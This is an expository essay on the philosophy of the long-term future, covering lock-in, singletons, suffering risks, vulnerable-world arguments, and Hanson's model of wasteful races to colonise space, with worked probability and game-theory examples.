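# Lock-in and global stable properties: must the future be centrally constrained to prevent lasting suffering?

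## The question and the ideas it rests on

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event that fixes some important feature of civilisation for a very long time. Writers often treat it as a danger, since a cruel ideology or a bad ruler might become permanent. But some lock-in may be desirable, because a future without mass suffering or ruinous competition for resources may depend on a rule that holds everywhere and never lapses. Such a rule seems to need someone strong enough to enforce it, though it is uncertain whether it does, and whether the enforcer would be less dangerous than what the rule prevents.

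A civilisation might spread over a thousand star systems, with life decent in 999 of them. The last one starts running vast numbers of conscious, suffering minds on its computers, perhaps as cheap labour, or perhaps because nobody there has noticed that they can suffer. If no outside power can make that system stop, the suffering goes on for as long as the system's rulers choose. If some outside power can, it is able to overrule a star system's government, and nothing obvious keeps it from doing the same to the other 999 on any matter. It could even order them to run suffering minds themselves. Much of the dispute is about whether a power that can stop one thing must also be able to stop anything else.

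### Long times and long distances

The dilemma is more than an ordinary political problem because civilisation may last far longer than a few centuries and spread beyond one planet. The philosopher Toby Ord opens *The Precipice* (2020) by saying that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, time enough for millions of generations. Settling space would add far more. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that life in space could plausibly last for trillions of years. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of star systems within eventual reach at roughly 10<sup>22</sup>.

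Over such spans, unlikely events become likely. Suppose that each of the thousand systems has one chance in a thousand, per century, of starting an atrocity. The chance that none does so is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, over one century and about 1 in 22,000 over ten. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, reasons this way about physical disasters such as self-replicating machines, and concludes that many independent actors will almost inevitably produce a galaxy-ending event unless some very widespread system of governance prevents it. These figures hold only if the systems are independent and the risk stays constant. If the systems share the same scruples, or if the risk falls fast enough as they mature, the chance that none ever starts an atrocity can stay well above zero.

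Distance makes enforcement slow, because no ship or message can travel faster than light. Suppose an offence occurs in a star system fifty light-years from the nearest force that could intervene. News of it takes fifty years to reach that force. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light then need another five hundred years, so they arrive 550 years after the offence. In general the delay is *d*/*c* + *d*/*v*, where *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light and *v* the speed of the ships. It cannot fall below 2*d*/*c*, which in this case is a century. An authority that wants to act sooner must have agents in every system before anything goes wrong, and those agents must act for decades on their own judgement.

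A moving frontier is even harder to police. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of interstellar colonisation in which competition selects for the fastest settlers. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an email answering questions from Wei Dai, Hanson argued that because the leading settlers already move at the highest speed they can sustain, the resources needed to catch a group that has slipped ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with its lead. Dai suggested that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

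No single enforcer can cover the largest scales, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of one another's reach. A reader's comment on Stone's essay says in passing, without a calculation, that our own group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years. A common enforcer can therefore uphold a rule only among places that can still affect one another, and for the rule to hold everywhere, each region beyond that reach has to keep it by itself.

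### Lock-in

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot and then sets. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, lists this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the claims his argument depends on, and calls it contentious. Disputing it requires knowing what "setting" means, and the literature offers two main answers.

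Ord gives the more natural definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues quote this definition but use one based on uncertainty instead. They consider a feature of the long-term future locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability.

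Finnveden and colleagues mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. For this observer, only effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, still count as chance. If uncertainty meant one particular person's ignorance instead, that person could lock something in just by learning about it from a good history book.

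The two definitions differ when rulers could change course but never will. Suppose a council governs the thousand systems and has made a harsh law. Its members do not age, and they have altered their own minds so that they will never want to repeal it. Under Ord's definition, the law is locked in if it is almost impossible to change. The council could easily repeal it by a vote, but nobody else could change it, so the answer depends on whose options count. Under the second definition the law is locked in, because a well-informed observer would expect it to last. MacAskill agrees in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he says that agents who keep shaping society in one way, though they could stop, are among the central cases the word "lock-in" should cover.

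The second definition also has problems. As Finnveden and colleagues admit, it does not distinguish a rash decree from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to hear a new one. It has no sharp threshold, since "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. It also counts some events that make nothing permanent. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the world's dominant power after advanced AI arrives. The winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but the outcome could still shape everything that follows. Even so, the second definition suits the present question better than Ord's, which has trouble with cases where something lasts because those able to change it do not want to. A ban on mass suffering, if it lasted, would probably last for that reason.

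What gets locked in also varies. Global value lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, is the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced subset of those that might once have prevailed, and none of them is at all likely to adopt values from outside it. The lock-in can be temporary, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* also describes the lock-in of institutions and of a distribution of resources or power.

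They can occur separately. A reliably enforced constitution might stay in force even after people stop believing in it. And if each star system can defend itself against much stronger attackers using few resources, the borders drawn at settlement might never move, even if the inhabitants' opinions change. This last possibility is the worst for those suffering in the thousandth system, because permanent borders protect their tormentors as well as everyone else.

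### Singletons

A power that could intervene is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

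Bostrom uses the word "agency" broadly. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. An agency also need not have a ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the cultures holding them would together count as one agency. A moral code that enforces itself might also count. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can monitor each other well enough, everyone else does better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if the code were also detailed enough to produce coordinated action worldwide.

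A singleton can leave most of life alone. It might contain many independent agents with clashing aims, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might control only a few background conditions and go almost unnoticed from day to day. A government of Earth alone is not a singleton if independent colonies lie within reach of Earth. Separate singletons can coexist only where they are too far apart to affect each other.

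According to Bostrom, all of them can solve global coordination problems. That makes the concept useful but also very broad. Because it covers republics, tyrants and shared moral codes, the claim that only a singleton could keep mass suffering out of the whole of civilisation is close to true by definition, and it leaves open whether anybody has to be in command. Some arrangements do fall outside the term. Guive Assadi's *Will humanity choose its future?* (2025) lists three conditions that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. The first is clearly a singleton, and the second may be one if the parties act closely enough as a unit. The third is not, if it results in a world of separate powers that can each defend themselves.

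Bostrom acknowledges the drawback that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". Rivals may overtake or invade a bad state, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours give its reformers a model, but a bad singleton faces none of these pressures.

### Suffering risks and existential catastrophe

The risk of harm like that in the thousandth system is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) defines this as the risk of an outcome in which beings suffer severely on a cosmic scale, far beyond the sum of everything suffered on Earth to date. The definition combines how many beings an outcome affects with how bad it is for each of them. Daniel describes factory farming as about as severe as an s-risk but much smaller in scope. He also says that the amount of suffering should be significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future anyway. An outcome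 can meet the first standard without meeting the second. The suffering in one star system full of tormented minds could easily surpass everything suffered on Earth and still be a small part of the total, if the future holds a great deal of suffering elsewhere.

Existential catastrophe is the older idea. Daniel quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe occurs when such an outcome happens. Ord connects this idea to lock-in. In his account, we lose our potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation remains intact. Human extinction and existential catastrophe can each occur without the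 other. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical hostile AI that ruins the future but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. As for extinction without existential catastrophe, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilisation.

Daniel presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, with one exception. In a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could conclude that civilisation had fulfilled its potential. On that view, an s-risk would have occurred without an existential catastrophe. It is even easier to reach that conclusion about a future with 999 good systems and one terrible one. How urgent it is to stop the terrible one therefore depends partly on ethics,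 particularly on whether happiness in one place can make up for agony in another.

The concept of existential catastrophe can also leave out harm done by the enforcer. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The expected value of the future would be 99 per cent of its full potential without the government and 95 per cent with it. The figures are invented, and a high enough risk of extinction would make the government the better choice. But a permanent loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as a drastic loss of potential, so anyone who considers only existential catastrophe will choose the government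 and ignore that loss.

### How the discussion developed

Hanson's 1998 paper raised the problem as a race to settle space. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom extended it to evolution in general. He argued that if competition would by default eliminate everything people value, only a singleton could prevent it, but he saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition would do this. His note on singletons, written in 2005, appeared in a journal the following year. During the 2010s researchers concerned with suffering, several of them at the Foundational Research Institute where Daniel worked, developed the idea of s-risks. Émile Torres then used the idea to argue against colonising space. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replied that such risks belong in the discussion but that Torres's Hobbesian picture of life in space was "largely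 flawed and unpersuasive". In 2022 MacAskill's book brought value lock-in to a general readership, and a paper by Finnveden and colleagues began to circulate. Forethought released the paper on its site in October 2023. The debate revived in 2025 with Assadi's paper on competition, Stone's essay on interstellar travel and MacAskill's on path-dependence. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which appeared in January 2026, urges people who care about the long-term future to avoid bad lock-ins and to improve whichever ones happen anyway.

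## What a global stable property is, and the argument for central constraint

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008) that any satisfactory future needs, if not a singleton, then "certain stable global properties". He wanted them to be strong enough to prevent a race to burn up the resources of space, the decay of life into frontier colonists that do little but replicate, and the torture of vast numbers of captive minds in obscure star systems. His wording distinguishes these properties from the power that might enforce them.

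A global stable property is a feature of the world that holds everywhere civilisation reaches and is very likely to last for a very long time. This is a working term rather than an established one.

### Every place and every time

Let X be a kind of event, such as one person enslaving another. The global property is that X does not happen anywhere within civilisation's reach for *T* years from a starting date. It is stable if the probability that it holds is close to one. Both *T* and the required probability are choices, so calling a property stable means little until both are specified. This is similar to one of the definitions collected in *What is lock-in*, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, but that definition does not require the property to hold everywhere.

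"On average, little X happens" is a much weaker claim than "X never happens anywhere". If 999 systems are free of slavery and the thousandth enslaves everyone in it, the average is one in a thousand, which may be low enough for someone who cares only about averages. But that single case makes the universal claim false, and founding more free systems doesn't change that. In a growing civilisation, the average could fall every century while the number of slaves rose.

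Some global stable properties don't come from lock-in. The light-speed limit, for example, holds everywhere and at all times, but no historical event established it. Lock-in can also occur without producing a shared rule, as when a thousand systems each entrench a different constitution.

A ban on slavery fits the definition if "ban" means that nobody is a slave, not merely that slavery is illegal. Each system can comply or fail by itself. Yudkowsky points out that a world that successfully prohibits slavery or child abuse must have some way of preventing agents from doing certain things with their computing power. Because interstellar travel is slow, an authority that waits for news of an offence can only limit how long each episode lasts, so meeting the "at no time" condition requires preventing offences on the spot.

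A ban on a weapon could mean that nobody uses it or that nobody has it. The second is harder to verify, because an inspector has to know about every workshop. It also tends to acquire an exception. If the enforcer keeps a stock to deter cheats, the property is only that nobody else has the weapon, and the most powerful actor is exempt.

A cap on resource use could apply to each system or to the total. An inspector could check a cap on each system separately, as with slavery. Separate checks would not be enough to enforce a cap on civilisation's total consumption, because the total could keep rising as the number of systems grew, even if every system kept to its own allowance.

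"Everyone is happy" has the logical form of a global stable property, since it means that nobody is unhappy anywhere or at any time, but it would be a terrible rule. People could break it simply by falling ill or losing a friend, and rulers could satisfy it by leaving nobody alive. To keep it true for living people, an authority would have to manage nearly every detail of their lives. A prohibition on specific acts requires much less, because people can comply by not doing them. The case for central constraint is most plausible for such prohibitions.

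### All-or-nothing and proportional harms

Prohibitions differ in how much damage a single violation does. If a harm is all-or-nothing, a single violation by anyone ruins everything. The damage from a proportional harm grows with the violator's resources, so a violator with few resources does little damage and leaves the rest of the world as it was.

Vacuum decay is the standard example of an all-or-nothing harm. In physics, the vacuum is the state that the fundamental fields settle into in empty space. That state may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If so, a violent enough event might push a small region into a lower-energy state. The region would then expand at close to the speed of light, changing the laws of physics and destroying all life wherever it reached. Nobody outside could see it coming. This is speculative because physicists do not know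 whether a lower-energy state exists, and even if it does, triggering the change may be beyond anyone's power.

"Everything" here means everything within reach. In a comment on Stone's essay, Jelle Donders suggested that settlers flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light would escape such a disaster. Dan Keys replied that speeds do not add up that way. If two ships leave the same point in opposite directions, each at 0.7 times the speed of light, their speed relative to each other is about 0.94 times the speed of light, so a signal or a catastrophe from one can still reach the other. Donders then accepted that the only survivors would be a thin shell of settlers forever fleeing the destruction.

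The harm from burning fuel that others could have used is closer to proportional to the number of systems that do it. If one of a thousand equal systems is wasteful, it wastes at most about a thousandth of the total, unless its waste helps it take over its neighbours.

Suffering is harder to classify. The number of minds a cruel ruler can torment depends on how much computing power the ruler has, which suggests that the harm is proportional. But some people hold that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for extreme suffering, and for them one violation might be enough to spoil the whole future. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galactic civilisation would be a wish to end astronomical suffering within it. If he is right, then even if suffering is a proportional harm, tolerating it could lead to the civilisation's destruction, which is an all-or-nothing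 harm.

### How small chances add up

The number of actors matters a great deal for all-or-nothing harms. Suppose there are *N* independent actors, each with a probability *p* of committing a violation in any given year. Each gets through a year without one with probability 1 − *p*. For nobody to commit a violation in *T* years, this has to happen *NT* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*NT*</sup>. When *p* is small, that is very nearly

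exp(−*NpT*),

where *NpT* is the expected number of violations.

If a thousand star systems each have a one-in-a-million risk of a violation every year, the chance of no violation is 37 per cent over 1,000 years and 0.005 per cent over 10,000. For a 99 per cent chance of no violation over a million years, each system would have to keep its yearly risk to about one in a hundred billion.

Ord applied this to a whole galaxy in a comment on Stone's essay. If people settled 100 billion systems, every century would carry 100 billion centuries' worth of danger from risks with no defence. He thinks one world might not find it very hard to reduce its risk to 1 per cent per century. Holding the whole galaxy to that level would require a risk of about one in ten trillion per system per century, and he is less sure this is possible. He thinks *N* should count independently governed systems rather than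 people, because doubling the number of governments might double the chance of a catastrophe, while doubling the population of a well-run system need not.

The formula assumes that the actors are independent, that *p* never changes, and that every attempt succeeds. Each assumption could be badly wrong.

If all thousand systems have the same culture, or leave their decisions to copies of the same machine, they may behave almost like a single actor. The chance of no violation is then roughly exp(−*pT*), or still 99 per cent after 10,000 years. But when one system does commit a violation, the others probably will too.

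Uncertainty about *p* creates a subtler kind of correlation. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced societies never commit the violation, and a 50 per cent chance that each has a yearly risk of two in a million. The average risk is still one in a million, but the chance of no violation can never fall below 50 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger does not exist. Ord makes the related point that only the objective risk has to be tiny. People do not need to be 99.999999999 per cent confident that it is.

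The risk might also fall over time. If it halves every century from the same starting point, the expected number of violations over all future time is only about 0.14, and the chance that none occurs is about 87 per cent. A slow decline is not enough, and Ord says that indefinite survival requires cutting the risk by some constant fraction each century, which may take a deliberate and permanent effort. Expansion makes this harder because the number of systems grows with the cube of time when settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed. The risk per system then has to fall faster than the inverse fourth power of time for the expected total number of violations to stay finite.

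If defenders stop 999 of every thousand attempted violations, the expected number of successful ones falls to a thousandth of what it would be without defence.

| A thousand systems, average starting risk one in a million a year | No violation in 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | In 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems, constant risk | 37% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| All systems behave as one | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
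| Equal odds of no risk anywhere or double the risk everywhere | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Defence stops 999 attempts in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

Uniformity and defence work very well for the first 10,000 years, but if the rate of risk stays constant, they only postpone the problem. Over a million years, a falling rate of risk works better than either.

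Defence also helps only against harm from outside, and captive minds are already inside the offender's territory, behind the offender's defences. Aviel Parrack, who had long opposed strong government in space because he feared tyranny, wrote in another comment on Stone's essay that in a universe that favours defenders, good civilisations can expect to survive, but so can horrific ones. He now suspects that even such a universe might need powerful governance.

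The same figures are far less alarming for proportional harms. Over 10,000 years, each of the thousand independent systems has about a 1 per cent chance of offending, so about ten of them will. By then, an all-or-nothing harm would almost certainly have destroyed civilisation, while a proportional harm would have affected about 1 per cent of it. That expected share is the same whether there are ten systems or ten billion. A large number of actors therefore does not by itself justify central constraint against proportional harms. Justifying it also requires the premise that even 1 per cent is intolerable, or that offenders will grow at everyone else's expense.

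### From a vulnerable world to a vulnerable universe

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) had already raised the problem of dangerous technology and many actors on a single planet. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

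Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would make it anyway, and he would have to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. A government could close physics departments, but the banned students would work out why. After a few cities were destroyed, it might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and raid homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

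Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. States also cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely too. Many actors pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

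He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold this low because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or world government. But civilisation could recover from a disaster of that size, so his main hypothesis does not establish an all-or-nothing harm. He mentions a stronger version in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, which is closer to what would be needed to justify a permanent constraint.

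The hypothesis also allows the constraint to be temporary, since Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The danger from easy nuclear weapons would end if someone found an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. The world would stay vulnerable permanently only if no such protection were possible and the technology were never lost. Strictly, the world could also leave the default condition without a government, through a change in people's motives. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

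Stone extended the idea to galaxies in 2025, and the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog later named the result the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Stone lists ten kinds of event that might destroy a civilisation of any size. For each, he guesses the probability that it is possible and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if it started. He gives self-replicating machines 100 and 75 per cent, vacuum decay 50 and 100, and artificial superintelligence 100 and 80. He gives several exotic possibilities, such as altering the constants of physics, a 10 per cent chance of being possible. He suspects that the list covers fewer than half of the real dangers, and compares himself to an ancient Roman trying to predict how artificial intelligence could bring down a modern society.

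If we multiply his two guesses for each item and treat the items as independent, the probability that at least one is both possible and fatal is above 99 per cent. He is far less confident elsewhere. In the comments, he explained that "probably" in his title meant a chance of just over 50 per cent. By February 2026, his estimate of the probability that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varied from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent.

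Finnveden went through the list item by item in a reply to Stone. He doubts that self-replicating machines would end an advanced civilisation, since it could probably watch for them and destroy what they built before they became too strong. He finds "societal collapse or loss of value" far too broad. It worries him, but he does not see why a collapse that started in one place would spread everywhere. He says only that he does not know much about several of the exotic physics items.

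On superintelligence and hostile aliens, Stone and Finnveden disagree about whether attackers have the advantage. Stone thinks that destruction is always easier than protection, and notes that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. Finnveden's best guess is that defenders would have the advantage in space, because an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny, very distant target that can keep moving unpredictably. He calls this just one argument and puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 per cent.

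They also disagree about vacuum decay. Stone based his 50 per cent on a survey, and Finnveden objected that the figure was for vacuum decay being possible in principle. The survey gave a significantly lower probability that anyone could cause it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden offered a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms. The counterexample works against Stone's general principle, but it leaves open whether anyone could cause vacuum decay.

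Finnveden's objections weaken the hypothesis without refuting it. Leaving out self-replicating machines, societal collapse, superintelligence and aliens, the same multiplication of Stone's guesses still gives about 71 per cent. Vacuum decay contributes most to that figure, and Stone's 50 per cent for it is probably too high. The remaining probabilities are one person's guesses about physics that may not exist, so the calculation mostly shows how much the case depends on a few exotic possibilities.

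Expansion can also make a civilisation safer at first and less safe later. In an illustrative model of Ord's, posted under Stone's essay, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle dead worlds. With one planet, the risk of losing every planet is about 10 per cent per century. It falls to a few in a million at about six planets, its lowest point, and rises to 63 per cent at a million planets. The numbers are arbitrary, but the model shows that a civilisation could need central constraint at one size and not at another.

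### The argument in five premises

Put together from these writers, the case for central constraint runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes, such as a future without mass suffering, require a prohibition that holds everywhere and lastingly.
2. Independent actors left unconstrained would violate that prohibition.
3. It is possible to keep a constraint in force for as long as it is needed.
4. Only a central authority could do so.
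5. What the constraint prevents outweighs what it risks.

If all five are true, civilisation should accept a global rule enforced by one authority that no other actor can overrule or escape.

How strict a prohibition the first premise requires depends on the harm. The prohibition must be absolute for vacuum decay, but if the harm is proportional, a future in which violations are rare and small might still be worth having.

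The calculation with *N* and *p* and the hypotheses of Bostrom and Stone are relevant to the second premise. But they concern destructive technology and do not show that independent societies would keep inflicting mass suffering, which depends on what those societies would want and what competition would force them to do.

As for the third, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly and to build institutions that keep pursuing them competently. Even if they are right, enforcing a rule against unwilling actors many light-years away is an additional task.

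The fourth premise is trivial if "central authority" covers every singleton in Bostrom's sense, including a moral code that everyone shares. The argument supports putting somebody in command only if the term means a distinct body with power over the rest, and that makes the premise controversial. Yudkowsky himself asked for stable global properties "if not a singleton", and Russell Wallace, commenting on *Singletons Rule OK*, thought that a torturer's neighbours could stop him by jointly threatening him with lasers.

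The fifth premise compares two dangers, so it can fail even when the other four hold. A stronger case for the third premise also makes the fifth harder to defend. If nobody could overthrow or evade an authority for millions of years, it could keep a good prohibition in force, but nobody could correct it if it enforced a bad one.

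## Destructive races for resources

The most developed argument for the second premise, that unconstrained independent actors would violate a lasting prohibition, comes from the economics of settling space. The prohibition here is a limit on burning resources, and the worry is that settlers who respect it will lose out to those who don't.

### Hanson's frontier

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* partly to explain why so much of the visible universe looks unused. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. Anyone who thinks colonists passed this way long ago has to explain why they left the rest of the light unused.

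In his model, ships called "seeds" land at "oases", which are stars or other places with usable resources. Each seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Colonists choose which oases to land at, how long to grow before launching, how fast and far the seeds fly, and what resources to devote to protecting them from dust and cosmic rays.

A colony with resources *R* can launch *R*/*C* seeds if each costs *C*. If *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the expected number of survivors is

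*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

At the very front of the wave every oasis is empty, so every seed that survives founds a colony. The front advances at a speed of *x*/*T*, where *x* is the length of a hop and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. If each colony founds three more, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further, found only two, and pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would form the new front, until some of them gave up a little more growth for a little more speed. This continues until colonies reach the strategy that makes *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G*, the average number of new colonies each one founds, at 1. On average, then, only one of the seeds a front colony launches survives to settle, so a colony that launches a million loses 999,999 of them.

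Such heavy losses make sturdy seeds extremely valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant and one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, one in a million will survive if the seeds are twice as resistant, and one in a thousand if they are four times as resistant. Colonists at the front would spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to get the first improvement.

The original colonists need not care about speed, as long as some of their descendants do and are free to act on it. A colony that is still growing quickly can launch many more seeds by waiting, so leaving as early as possible does not produce the fastest wave. When the risk in flight is constant, colonists at the front launch only after local growth has started to slow. Hanson infers that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has long been accelerating,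 began to slow.

Some colonists fall behind the front by chance. They meet more competition for oases, stay longer at each one and try poorer ones. But as long as they keep their ancestors' preferences, they go on chasing the front instead of building lasting civilisations. They have no patience for projects that yield resources slowly, such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

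The wave uses up whatever supports rapid growth but, despite the paper's title, may leave behind most of the starlight, stellar mass and dust, which a patient civilisation might value most. Hanson allows that slower waves could follow and live on these leftovers, and he says that neglecting them is perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed, would reach about half the volume (0.79<sup>3</sup> is 0.49). How much a race destroys therefore depends on how much of the lasting value lies in the resources that support rapid growth, which the model does not specify.

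The model's most important assumption is that nobody can enforce property rights in virgin oases, so whoever lands first owns the place. Hanson stated this condition in a summary he posted in March 1998. If settlers could claim a star from a distance and have the claim respected, they would gain nothing by arriving early. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against ships moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The light-speed limit also means that nobody can catch a sufficiently fast leader just by building a better engine.

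How much the race consumes depends on the resources needed for travel. If a small part of a star system's resources were enough to launch seeds at the highest useful speed, even the most aggressive settlers would leave the rest. The number of hops also matters, because selection needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model of long-range colonisation that uses limited resources and has only a few generations. In the long-range model, competition would have less opportunity to change what settlers want. But the paper also notes that this model is not optimised for speed, so competitors might switch to a more wasteful approach.

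Bostrom used Hanson's result to argue for a singleton. He lists "a future space colonization race that would burn up our cosmic commons" among the global coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, and says that Hanson's model predicts such a race in the absence of a singleton. This goes slightly further than the paper, because Hanson assumes unowned territory, varied values and colonies free to act on them, and a world without a singleton could lack all of these. Neighbours might respect one another's claims, or the first settlers might copy their values so faithfully that selection had no variation to act on. In *Rapacious hardscrapple frontier* (2008), Hanson puts the condition more loosely, saying that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

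Hanson's model supports the second premise where its assumptions hold, because the colonists who burn the most resources would eventually occupy the front. But it supports the premise only for waste, since it doesn't cover whether the colonists, or any minds they create, suffer.

### An illustrative race

Settlers who dislike waste might still race, as a hypothetical example shows. Two rivals can settle a region containing 100 units of resources. Slow settlers keep 90 per cent of what they take, while fast ones keep 50 per cent because they burn the rest on the way. If both choose the same speed, they divide the region equally, but if only one is fast, it gets everywhere first and takes the whole region.

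| Units a settler keeps | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | 45 | 0 |
| Races | 50 | 25 |

Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up with 25, although both could have had 45.

If racing is much more destructive and leaves only 10 per cent of the resources, a settler who races alone keeps 10 units instead of the 45 it would have had by going slowly, so neither rival is tempted to start a race. Either might still race out of fear, since a settler who expects the other to race can keep 5 units by racing too and nothing by going slowly. Mutual reassurance would be enough to prevent this.

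Reassurance stops working when there are ten rivals. If all go slowly, each keeps 9 units, but one that races alone keeps 10. If all ten race, each keeps only one. When a racer keeps a fraction *k* of what it takes, one of *n* otherwise peaceful rivals gains by racing if 100*k* is greater than 90/*n*. With a thousand rivals, a lone racer would still gain if racing destroyed 99.9 per cent of everything, because it would keep 0.1 units instead of 0.09. Having many actors is therefore dangerous here even if none is malicious or careless.

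All this relies on the assumption that one racer can take everything. If there are two rivals and racing burns half of what a racer captures, a racer who could reach only 80 of the 100 units would keep 40, and would do better to stay slow. Racing is worthwhile only if the racer captures more than 90 units.

### Races that everyone regrets and races that someone wants

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks people too often conflate. One is negative-sum competition, where the result is worse for every participant than some available alternative. Examples include the race between the two rivals above and an arms race in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere.

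The remedy is an agreement backed by credible and stable commitments. Carlsmith grants that this is hard to achieve, but everyone involved wants it to succeed, and he is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. The two rivals in the example would each gain 20 units from a treaty to go slowly. If only one cheats, it gains 5 units, so a penalty of more than 5 would deter both from cheating. Someone must be able to impose that penalty, however, which is hard on a moving frontier. If the parties can solve that problem, premise 2 is true only of actors who have not yet made an agreement, and they all have a reason to make one.

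The other problem arises when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. The assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in competitive disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Both need resources, so the utilitarian can gather them in the same way as the machine, and the two differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

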